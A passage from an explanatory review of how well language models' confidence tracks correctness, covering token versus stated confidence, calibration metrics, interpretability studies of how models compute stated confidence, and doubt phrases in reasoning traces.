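When measured after the bare question, token confidence ranks answers only a little better than guessing, and stated confidence clearly outperforms it. Token confidence does better than stated confidence on average when it is measured under the original prompt. Its AUROC was higher with that prompt in all 20 settings, so the context changed the ranking of the answers and not only the scale of the scores.

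The instruction to answer briefly accounts for most of this change. When Kim and Kang added it to the question and kept the label in the reply, AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. The brevity instruction probably helps because a chat model given a bare question tends to start with a full sentence, such as "The bridge opened in". The probability of starting with "1931" is then low even if the model has little uncertainty about the year, and it varies with how the model tends to phrase its answers.

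Average token ECE was practically the same after the bare question (0.309) and under the original prompt (0.308) because changes in opposite directions in different settings canceled out. Within each setting, the gap between stated and token ECE changed by an average of 0.287, nearly as large as the average gap after the bare question (0.304).

Expected calibration error (ECE) can never be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, an average token confidence of 0.15 with the bare question means an ECE of at least 0.55, while an average of 0.73 with the original prompt allows an ECE as low as 0.03. If the model gets only 30% right, the minimums are 0.15 and 0.43, which favors the bare question. The experiment followed this pattern. Token confidence was better calibrated under the original prompt in 8 of the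 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where it was below 50%.

Whether stated or token confidence scored better depended on the context in 8 of the 20 settings under each measure. This counts only reversals that were statistically clear in both contexts.

### Why ECE and AUROC can disagree

After the bare question, token confidence had the lower ECE on average, but stated confidence had the higher AUROC. The stated numbers were far too high, averaging 0.91 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones, which made the ECE large. Right answers still tended to get higher numbers, which explains the higher AUROC. Token confidence was low, and so close to the accuracy on hard questions, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

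Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 stated 100% confidence on every one of a set of arithmetic problems and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the confidence scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones because they were all the same.

When a developer is deciding which answers to check, how confidence ranks the answers matters more than its absolute level. Kim and Kang's results favor token confidence for this ranking, provided the developer measures it under the prompt that produced the answer. The stated confidence omits some of the information about correctness in the token probabilities.

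The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the original prompt improved the AUROC of token confidence in only 9 of 20 settings. It also shrank when the models chose from lettered options, where context never changed which score had the better AUROC. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

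### What the context explains about the earlier dispute

The prompt under which the probability is read matters for studies that used real token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of this kind with GPT-3, reading the probability of the answer's key token under a prompt that also asked for confidence. On five sets of questions, that probability had an average AUROC of 0.62, against 0.54 for stated confidence. Kim and Kang found the same ordering under their original prompt, but their results suggest that reading the probability after a bare question could have reversed Xiong and colleagues' result.

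Published studies differ in whether the prompt they use to estimate a model's probability also asks for its confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies, which used fifteen methods of estimating this probability, including agreement between samples. Six methods clearly used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, five used one that did, and the papers didn't specify which kind they used for the other four.

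*Just Ask for Calibration* and Xiong and colleagues both mainly compared stated confidence with agreement between samples, so their disagreement more plausibly comes from the questions they used. *Just Ask for Calibration* used factual questions, on which a post-trained model can give the same false answer every time. The clearest case is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where GPT-4's stated confidence was much better than agreement at picking which answers to keep (0.62 against 0.46 on a measure of accuracy as the least confident answers are dropped). Xiong and colleagues saw the largest gain from agreement in arithmetic with written working, where a slip can lead to a different wrong number each time. This explanation fits the results, but neither paper tested it directly.

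More recent evidence also suggests that agreement is not always the better method. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.573 for agreement among four samples. Stated confidence also scored higher than agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

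The context also doesn't explain Lin and colleagues' result on questions with many right answers, because the probability is split among those answers whatever the prompt.

### Weaknesses of stated numbers

Stated confidence depends on wording too. In a separate test, Kim and Kang put an answer they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but only 0.074 more than a wrong answer from another model. When the correct answer was in the other accepted form, the wrong answers got 0.019 more confidence than it did.

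When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it also gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't identify who had written each answer, so the extra confidence may reflect how plausible the answer already was to the model. These tests show that stated confidence is a poor way to check answers from other sources, even though it ranks a model's own answers fairly well.

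Models also use very few different numbers to state their confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and suggested that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues counted only eight different values in Qwen3-32B's confidence ratings on 872 film reviews, and more than half of the ratings were exactly 95%. A scale from 0 to 9 didn't help, since most answers got an 8 or a 9. The numbers stayed just as concentrated when the model reasoned before answering.

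This coarseness limits the choice of cutoffs. A company might want to accept Qwen's labels automatically only if they are at least 98% accurate, and send the rest to a person. If it sends the least confident 23.6% of reviews to a person, the accuracy on the rest is 97.9%, just short of the target. The next available cutoff sends 39.7%, because all the reviews in between have the same stated confidence.

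Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the missing detail from the probabilities of the digits. When a model prints "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't print, and decoding discards them. The method replaces each printed digit with its average under those probabilities:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(10\,p_d + q_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of $d$ as the tens digit and $q_d$ its probability as the units digit. Say the model gives the tens digit a 60% chance of being 9, 30% of being 8 and 10% of being 7. The tens then contribute 85. If the units digit is 5 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise, it adds 4, for a confidence of 89. For another answer, the model might give the 9 a probability of 98% and the 8 only 2%, which raises the total to 93.8. Both answers would have been printed as 95%.

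The formula treats the two digits as independent, which isn't quite true. The units digit might be different after an 8 than after a 9, but services that release probabilities give them only for the digits the model printed. The error should be small because the tens digit makes up most of the total.

With this method, Qwen's confidence took at least 630 different values on each of the four datasets, up from at most 12. In the film review example, the company could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. The method needs no extra model calls. But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. The digits' probabilities mostly break ties between answers with the same stated number, and they don't correct the overconfidence. Lin and colleagues tried an early version in 2022 that averaged over the model's five most likely tokens, and it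 also gave only a small improvement. Neither version works where the provider withholds token probabilities.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Kim and Kang measured how much several choices changed the gap between stated and token confidence. Where an effect's size depended on the context, the table lists the figure for the bare question first, then the figure for the original prompt.

| Choice | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
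|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Exact or looser matching when marking answers | 0.181; 0.005 | 0.033; 0.027 |
| Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own | 0.054; 0.224 | 0.061; 0.093 |
| Averaging over the answer's tokens or using only the first | 0.054; 0.060 | 0.070; 0.026 |
| Formula for estimating ECE | up to 0.027; up to 0.010 | does not apply |

A comparison should therefore give the full prompt under which the researchers read the token probability, including the chat template and where the answer starts. The bare question and the instruction to answer briefly led to different winners in several settings, so it isn't enough to say that the prompt "did not ask for confidence", which is true of both. The stated number, the token probability and the verdict must all refer to the model's own answer. Kim and Kang also recommend reporting AUROC alongside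 ECE, and naming a winner only if the statistical interval for the gap excludes zero.

A common way to judge confidence scores can overrate coarse ones. It plots accuracy against the share of answers set aside and measures the area under the curve. Many programs draw straight lines between the available cutoffs, as if a user could set aside half of the answers marked 95% and keep the better half. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this overrated agreement between samples so much that it ranked first of five methods. It ranked last when they drew the curve in steps, which reflects the cutoffs a user has.

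A developer who uses token confidence to decide which answers to show should measure it with the same prompt that produces those answers, and choose the cutoff from those measurements. Kim and Kang also tried correcting the scores with a formula fitted in a different context. In all 20 settings, the corrected scores were less accurate than those from a formula fitted in the same context where it was applied.

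## How a model computes the confidence it states

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the number could come from its token probabilities, a separate judgment of the answer, or a habit of writing high numbers. Three studies from 2026 examined the internals of open models to find out which. Their findings seem to conflict, because one found that the number comes from a real self-evaluation and another found that it does not depend on the model's internal information about its own accuracy.

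### A confidence signal just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, the rating instructions and then the label "Confidence:".

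Activations at the line break draw only on earlier tokens, so they cannot depend on the rating instructions that follow. If they already encode the model's confidence, the model formed it without being asked for a rating, although the prompt opens by introducing an answer the model gave earlier, which might itself invite an evaluation. If the model works out its confidence only on request, the signal should first appear at the colon after "Confidence", where the model produces the rating.

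The first experiment used activation steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one position and layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}})$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{high}}$ is the average activation over 25 answers rated "Almost certain", $\bar{h}_{\text{low}}$ is the average over 25 rated "No chance", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. All 50 answers were right, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. Steering at the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word, also had no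 effect, which counts against the idea that the model derives its rating from the same computation that chose the answer.

Steering might impose a signal that the model doesn't normally use. Activation patching avoids this by using the model's own activations. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's confidence rating fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

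The reverse experiment, called ablation, replaces the activations at one position with an average and leaves the rest intact. Ablating the line break partly disrupted the confidence ratings, so the model uses the signal there but doesn't rely on it alone.

The line break might still carry the content of the answer, such as "1931", rather than a level of confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between unrelated questions. If the model is almost certain when the bridge opened but receives the activations from a question it was unsure about, its rating for the bridge goes down, although the question and answer haven't changed. Swaps in the other direction raised the rating. The researchers also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings, to measure how much any foreign activation disturbs the model, and these swaps changed the ratings less.

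A final experiment traced how confidence information moves through the prompt by blocking attention between positions. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to gather its confidence at the line break and retrieve it later.

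This is probably not the only route, since blocking it left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the signal also travels through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. The patching results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that writes a reasoning trace. In Magistral, however, ablating the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the trace also carried the signal.

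### What the signal measures

Activations at the line break carry information about Gemma's stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities provide. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations explained a further 38 percentage points.

But this extra information explains the model's stated confidence, not whether its answer is right. Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than average token log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The 38 points could therefore reflect biases as well as knowledge.

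Two related studies suggest that stated confidence largely reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities in four models, including GPT-4o, and found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, but combining the two improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether the model would later answer or abstain substantially better than it predicted correctness. Activations after the answer already predicted that choice before the model was told it could abstain.

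The signal does contain some information about errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to check its own trivia answers. It accepted 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74). A probe on the line break scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis.

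Those figures are for predicting Gemma's verdict, so they don't show whether the activations track the truth. A harder test is whether the activations predict which wrong answers Gemma will correct. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.61, while neither stated confidence nor any other output-based measure did meaningfully better than chance. This weak signal suggests that the activations hold some useful information that is missing from the stated confidence.

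### A separate direction for accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a more accurate signal. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their most detailed results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model a question to solve and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They also had it answer each question 50 times and counted how often it was right.

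They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts that accuracy as a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy when questions with similar outputs were grouped together. On test questions, probes of this kind explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. Other probes predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, and explained up to 85% of the variation in that confidence.

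The weights $w$ of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. A standard way to compare two directions is their cosine,

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\,\lVert w_2 \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state accurate confidence but fails to read it out.

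The low cosine is weak evidence by itself. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated outputs. Suppose one probe reads only the 12th number in the activations and another reads only the 40th. Their directions are perpendicular, but their outputs are correlated if those two numbers rise and fall together from question to question.

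Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding ten directions for each signal instead of one. Removing all ten stated-confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the accuracy probe's explanatory power, depending on the layer. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the stated-confidence probe's explanatory power. The strongest correlation between the two sets was 0.40. The signals are mostly separate in this model, with a modest overlap.

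They then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's ratings. For each question, they took the probe's estimate as the target and steered the model's activations by the amount that should make it state that number. On mathematics problems, steering cut the calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. These scores use the average of 50 steered ratings per question.

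The improvement shows that the probe's estimates are good and that steering can control the stated number. But the model may still not have learned to use its own accuracy signal, since the researchers supplied the target. A developer who already has the probe could display its estimate instead of steering the model.

### Solving and rating in the same prompt

Miao and Ungar also tested whether asking for a solution and a rating together changes the relationship between the confidence and accuracy signals. They used one prompt to have the model rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it, and another to have it solve the problem and give a rating. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activation on low-confidence cases from the average on high-confidence cases, and did the same for low and high accuracy. The cosine between the two resulting directions reached +0.26 with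 the rating-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of working on a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

The details of the experiment don't fit that explanation well. The joint prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning that could affect its rating. The reversal must come from the request to do both tasks, or from differences in which problems received high ratings. For example, if the model gave higher ratings to a type of problem that it often got wrong, the two directions could point opposite ways even if solving and rating didn't interfere with each other.

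These cosines also aren't comparable with the figure of 0.04, because they come from differences between averages and not from probe weights. The large change from +0.26 to −0.63 doesn't mean that a rating given after a finished reasoning trace would be worse. The evidence better supports the narrower advice to ask for the answer and the confidence rating separately when steering. When Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence in responses that contained both, stronger steering also made the model less accurate.

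### A circuit that raises the number

Neither study explains why stated confidence is usually too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the components responsible in two post-trained 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the true one to make a second version of the conversation. They measured how strongly the model favored high ratings in each version by subtracting the average logit of numbers between 0 and 30 from that of numbers between 70 and 99. They kept the cases in which inserting the truth sharply *lowered* the model's confidence. Then they used a faster approximation of patching to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

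The result was a small circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behavior. Its 3,000 connections were less than 0.6% of the total but reproduced more than 85% of the effect by themselves. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

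Zhao and colleagues selected wrong answers that the model trusted more than the correct ones, which affects how to interpret the circuit. In a control experiment, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct one. So the circuit seems to respond to whether the model chose an answer, not whether the answer is correct. This fits the evidence that stated confidence tracks commitment, and resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

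To reduce the overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues intervened on the ten highest-ranked components while the model was producing its rating. For steering, they subtracted part of the difference between the components' activations for the model's wrong answers and for the true answers. For ablation, they replaced the activations with a fixed average. The table gives results on PopQA, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. As with ECE, lower is better.

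| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

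### Why the lowest ECE isn't the best result

An ECE of 0.018 looks nearly perfect, but always stating the overall accuracy would bring it to zero, as in the earlier example of the 100 answers. The Brier score helps to detect this. If answers in the same bin have the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-p\bigr)^2$$

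Here $p$ is the model's overall accuracy. The middle term penalizes miscalibration. The last term rewards separating answers into groups with different accuracy, and it is zero if every answer gets the same confidence.

The interventions change only the ratings, so $p$ is the same in every row for Llama. Ablation gave a lower ECE than steering at 0.5 but a higher Brier score. Better calibration should have lowered the Brier score, so the ratings almost certainly separated right answers from wrong ones less well under ablation.

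The ablated Llama may have lost nearly all information about which of its answers were more likely to be right. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the ablated Llama scored 0.161. Its scores before the intervention suggest that its accuracy was close to 20%. If its original ratings were nearly constant, subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score (0.495 − 0.570²) leaves 0.170 for $p(1-p)$, which means an accuracy of about 22%. The ablated model was probably stating something close to its average accuracy for every question, which gives an excellent ECE but removes any signal of which answers are more uncertain.

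Qwen's result with steering at 0.5 is more convincing. At strength 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model with 17% accuracy would score if it gave every answer 0% confidence. If Qwen's accuracy was 17%, stating 17% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.141. Steering at 0.5 gave a lower score, 0.130, so the ratings still carried some information about individual answers. Moderate steering seems mostly to rescale the ratings, while stronger steering pushes them all toward the same low value.

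Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which rescales stated ratings without access to the network. It fits a simple curve to the ratings using answers already marked right or wrong. It reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA and keeps the ranking of the answers. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as evidence about where the overconfidence arises, not as a better way to calibrate a model.

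### Self-evaluation or failed readout?

The first two studies are compatible if the model has at least two signals. One forms before the answer and reflects how likely the model is to get the question right. The other forms after the answer and reflects how firmly the model accepts its answer. The stated confidence comes mainly from the second signal, which is related to correctness but is also biased toward the model's own choice.

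Kumaran and colleagues' follow-up study of Gemma provides some direct evidence for this. They trained one probe to estimate how reliably the model could answer a question and another to predict whether it would reject its answer. The probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.007. A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, as with Miao and Ungar's probes, but the second probe still predicted which answers Gemma would change after the researchers controlled for the first. The original studies differ in other ways that might matter. Kumaran and colleagues tested a post-trained model with 27 billion parameters after it had answered, while Miao and Ungar's main analysis examined a base model a quarter of that size before it answered.

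It is less certain that the accuracy signal is information the model has about itself. A probe learns any pattern that predicts its labels. For instance, questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, so a probe can predict errors by detecting obscurity, even if the model never uses obscurity to estimate its own accuracy. In small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer did as well as probes or better. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes one way to isolate information specific to a model, which is to train a probe on a different model's activations for the same questions. If that probe predicts the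 first model's mistakes equally well, the signal was in the questions.

Question difficulty can't fully explain why activations predict correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as activations did, but activations still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also ranked answers within each question, so difficulty alone can't explain its advantage over token probabilities.

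Comparisons of calibration are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in three subject areas, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that makes forecasts. But researchers fit a probe to answers marked right or wrong, which tends to calibrate it, and they don't adjust the stated confidence in the same way. A fairer test would compare AUROC, or rescale the stated confidence using the same marked answers.

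Information that a probe can read from the activations may not affect the stated number. In Gemma, probes could read confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect. Miao and Ungar steered the direction for stated confidence but didn't test whether changing the accuracy direction would change the rating. Their results therefore support the claim that the rating leaves out useful information, but don't yet establish that the model has a working estimate of its own accuracy that it doesn't report.

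The three main studies cover open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, mostly answering short questions with a single right answer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering cut expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. It is still unknown whether the largest current models compute their stated confidence in the same way.

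## Doubt in the reasoning trace and in the final answer

Models that write a reasoning trace before answering often express far more doubt in the trace than in the answer. A model may write "Wait, maybe it was 1932" several times before answering "The bridge opened in 1931." If such phrases reflect the model's uncertainty, the trace contains information that the answer leaves out. But they might also be a writing habit the model learned in training.

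### Scoring each step of a trace

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording of each step in a trace matches the model's confidence in that step. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the decisiveness $D$ of each step $s$ from 0 to 1. On short texts, its ratings correlated closely with people's (0.88). The researchers estimated the model's confidence $C$ on the same scale and gave each step the score

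$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|.$$

Suppose the step "Wait, maybe it was 1932" has a decisiveness of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.9. It scores 0.4, because its wording conveys much less confidence than the model has. Another step, "So the bridge opened in 1931", has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.85, so it scores 0.9. A trace with only these two steps would score 0.65, their average.

They measured confidence in three ways. DeepConf uses the probabilities $p_j$ of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position:

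$$C = \frac{1}{8}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j\right), \quad \text{capped at 1.}$$

The first measure is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. With five candidates, an even split gives 0.20, while 99% on one token and 0.25% on each of the others gives 0.60. The second measure, RCC, also starts from token probabilities, but it weights them using the model's activations and carries doubt from earlier steps into later ones. The third measure is agreement between samples, where the model rewrites a step ten times from the same starting point and the confidence is the share of versions consistent with the original.

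The seven models had between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The questions covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning, multi-step everyday reasoning and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). Scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, so decisiveness and confidence typically differed by 0.22 to 0.36.

The three measures often gave different results for the same traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its average confidence was 0.82 by RCC, 0.70 by agreement and 0.61 by DeepConf. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with agreement. So the wording reflects token probabilities fairly well but poorly predicts whether the model would write the same thing again.

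The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the correlations because they depend on how each measure is scaled. If DeepConf divided by 6 instead of 8, the two values in the example above would be 0.27 and 0.80. A high score also doesn't prove that the wording carries information. For example, a model that always sounded 0.7 sure, with confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, would score 0.9.

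Some of the apparent overconfidence arises because the model's confidence is itself too high, and its words match that confidence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of the AIME problems right but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68, and its confidence stayed at 0.65 or above by all three measures.

### More doubt in the words, little change in confidence

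To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistant models with versions of the same models that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces in mathematics and science. Typical traces grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 7,000 and 10,000. The table gives the values before and after this training.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | Confidence (DeepConf) | Score (RCC) | Score (DeepConf) |
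|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

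Llama sounded much less sure after the training, although both measures of its confidence had risen or stayed the same. Qwen's confidence, as measured by DeepConf, fell somewhat, but its decisiveness fell much further. The added doubt therefore did not faithfully reflect the models' confidence.

This conclusion depends on token probabilities, since the comparison doesn't report agreement between samples. Token probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is, so a stock phrase such as "Wait, let me check" could get a high confidence score even when the model is unsure of its answer.

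Reasoning training doesn't always produce the same mismatch. Qwen3-8B, which had its own reasoning training, scored only 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam by DeepConf because its wording expressed much less certainty than its token probabilities indicated. A version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 0.79, with more certain wording and lower token confidence than Qwen3-8B.

Gani and colleagues tested prompts on reasoning models that help non-reasoning models match their wording to their confidence, including one that describes the model as having good insight into its own certainty. Accuracy rose, but the average match between wording and confidence hardly changed.

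### Where "wait" comes from

The mismatch would make sense if models learn phrases of doubt by imitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on mathematics rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but only one model began to write "wait" regularly. Another model's accuracy rose from 11% to 91% while it wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

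After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 models began using "wait". In OLMo 3, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a training stage that included such traces and came before reinforcement learning. Models therefore seem to get the word mainly from text that other models wrote.

The word "wait" can still be informative even though the model inherited it from its base model. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo 3 partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error they had inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so "wait" was a better sign of an error but also appeared more often after correct steps.

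Most uses of "wait" can still be false alarms. If one step in ten contains an error, the figures after reinforcement learning mean that only about 24% of the steps followed by "wait" are wrong. That share varies between models, so a count of such words in one model can't be compared directly with a count in another.

### Using hedges in the trace to predict errors

Hedges in a trace do help to predict whether the answer is wrong. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges such as "maybe" and signs of checking such as "let me verify" in traces from seven models. They built a separate word list for each model and combined the counts as

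$$\frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks} + 1}.$$

A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and no checks scores 6. Over 5,455 multiple-choice answers, this ratio of hedges to checks separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the models' stated confidence. Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, which needed ten samples per question. About a quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96% of their answers were right, compared with roughly 80% of all answers.

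But this success may come mostly from models hedging more on hard questions. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that text models were 14 percentage points less accurate when their traces expressed doubt. They then had Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces for the same problem. In the model's reasoning mode, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between traces with and without doubt. Traces in which the model corrected itself were right 27 points more often.

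The findings are compatible, because doubt can indicate that a question is difficult without showing which attempts at it failed. A developer could use hedges to decide which questions to send to a person, but the results for Qwen3-4B suggest that hedges are less useful for choosing between several answers to the same question. Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar lack of connection between doubt and correctness among answers to the same question, in models that also read images. But their models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they recorded only whether doubt appeared, while Pandey and colleagues also measured the amount of doubt and checking.

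### Why the final answer's tokens look certain

Token confidence is harder to interpret after reasoning, because the model has usually settled on an answer in the trace by then. If the trace ends with "so the bridge opened in 1931", the model will almost certainly print 1931 next, whether or not that year is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning.

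The probability of an answer $a$ to question $x$ is an average over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose 55% of a model's reasoning traces settle on 1931, 30% on 1932 and 15% on 1934. After each trace, the model gives that trace's year a token probability of about 0.99, although at most 55% of the answers can be right. The model's uncertainty is in which trace it writes, so a single trace doesn't show it, but sampling several would.

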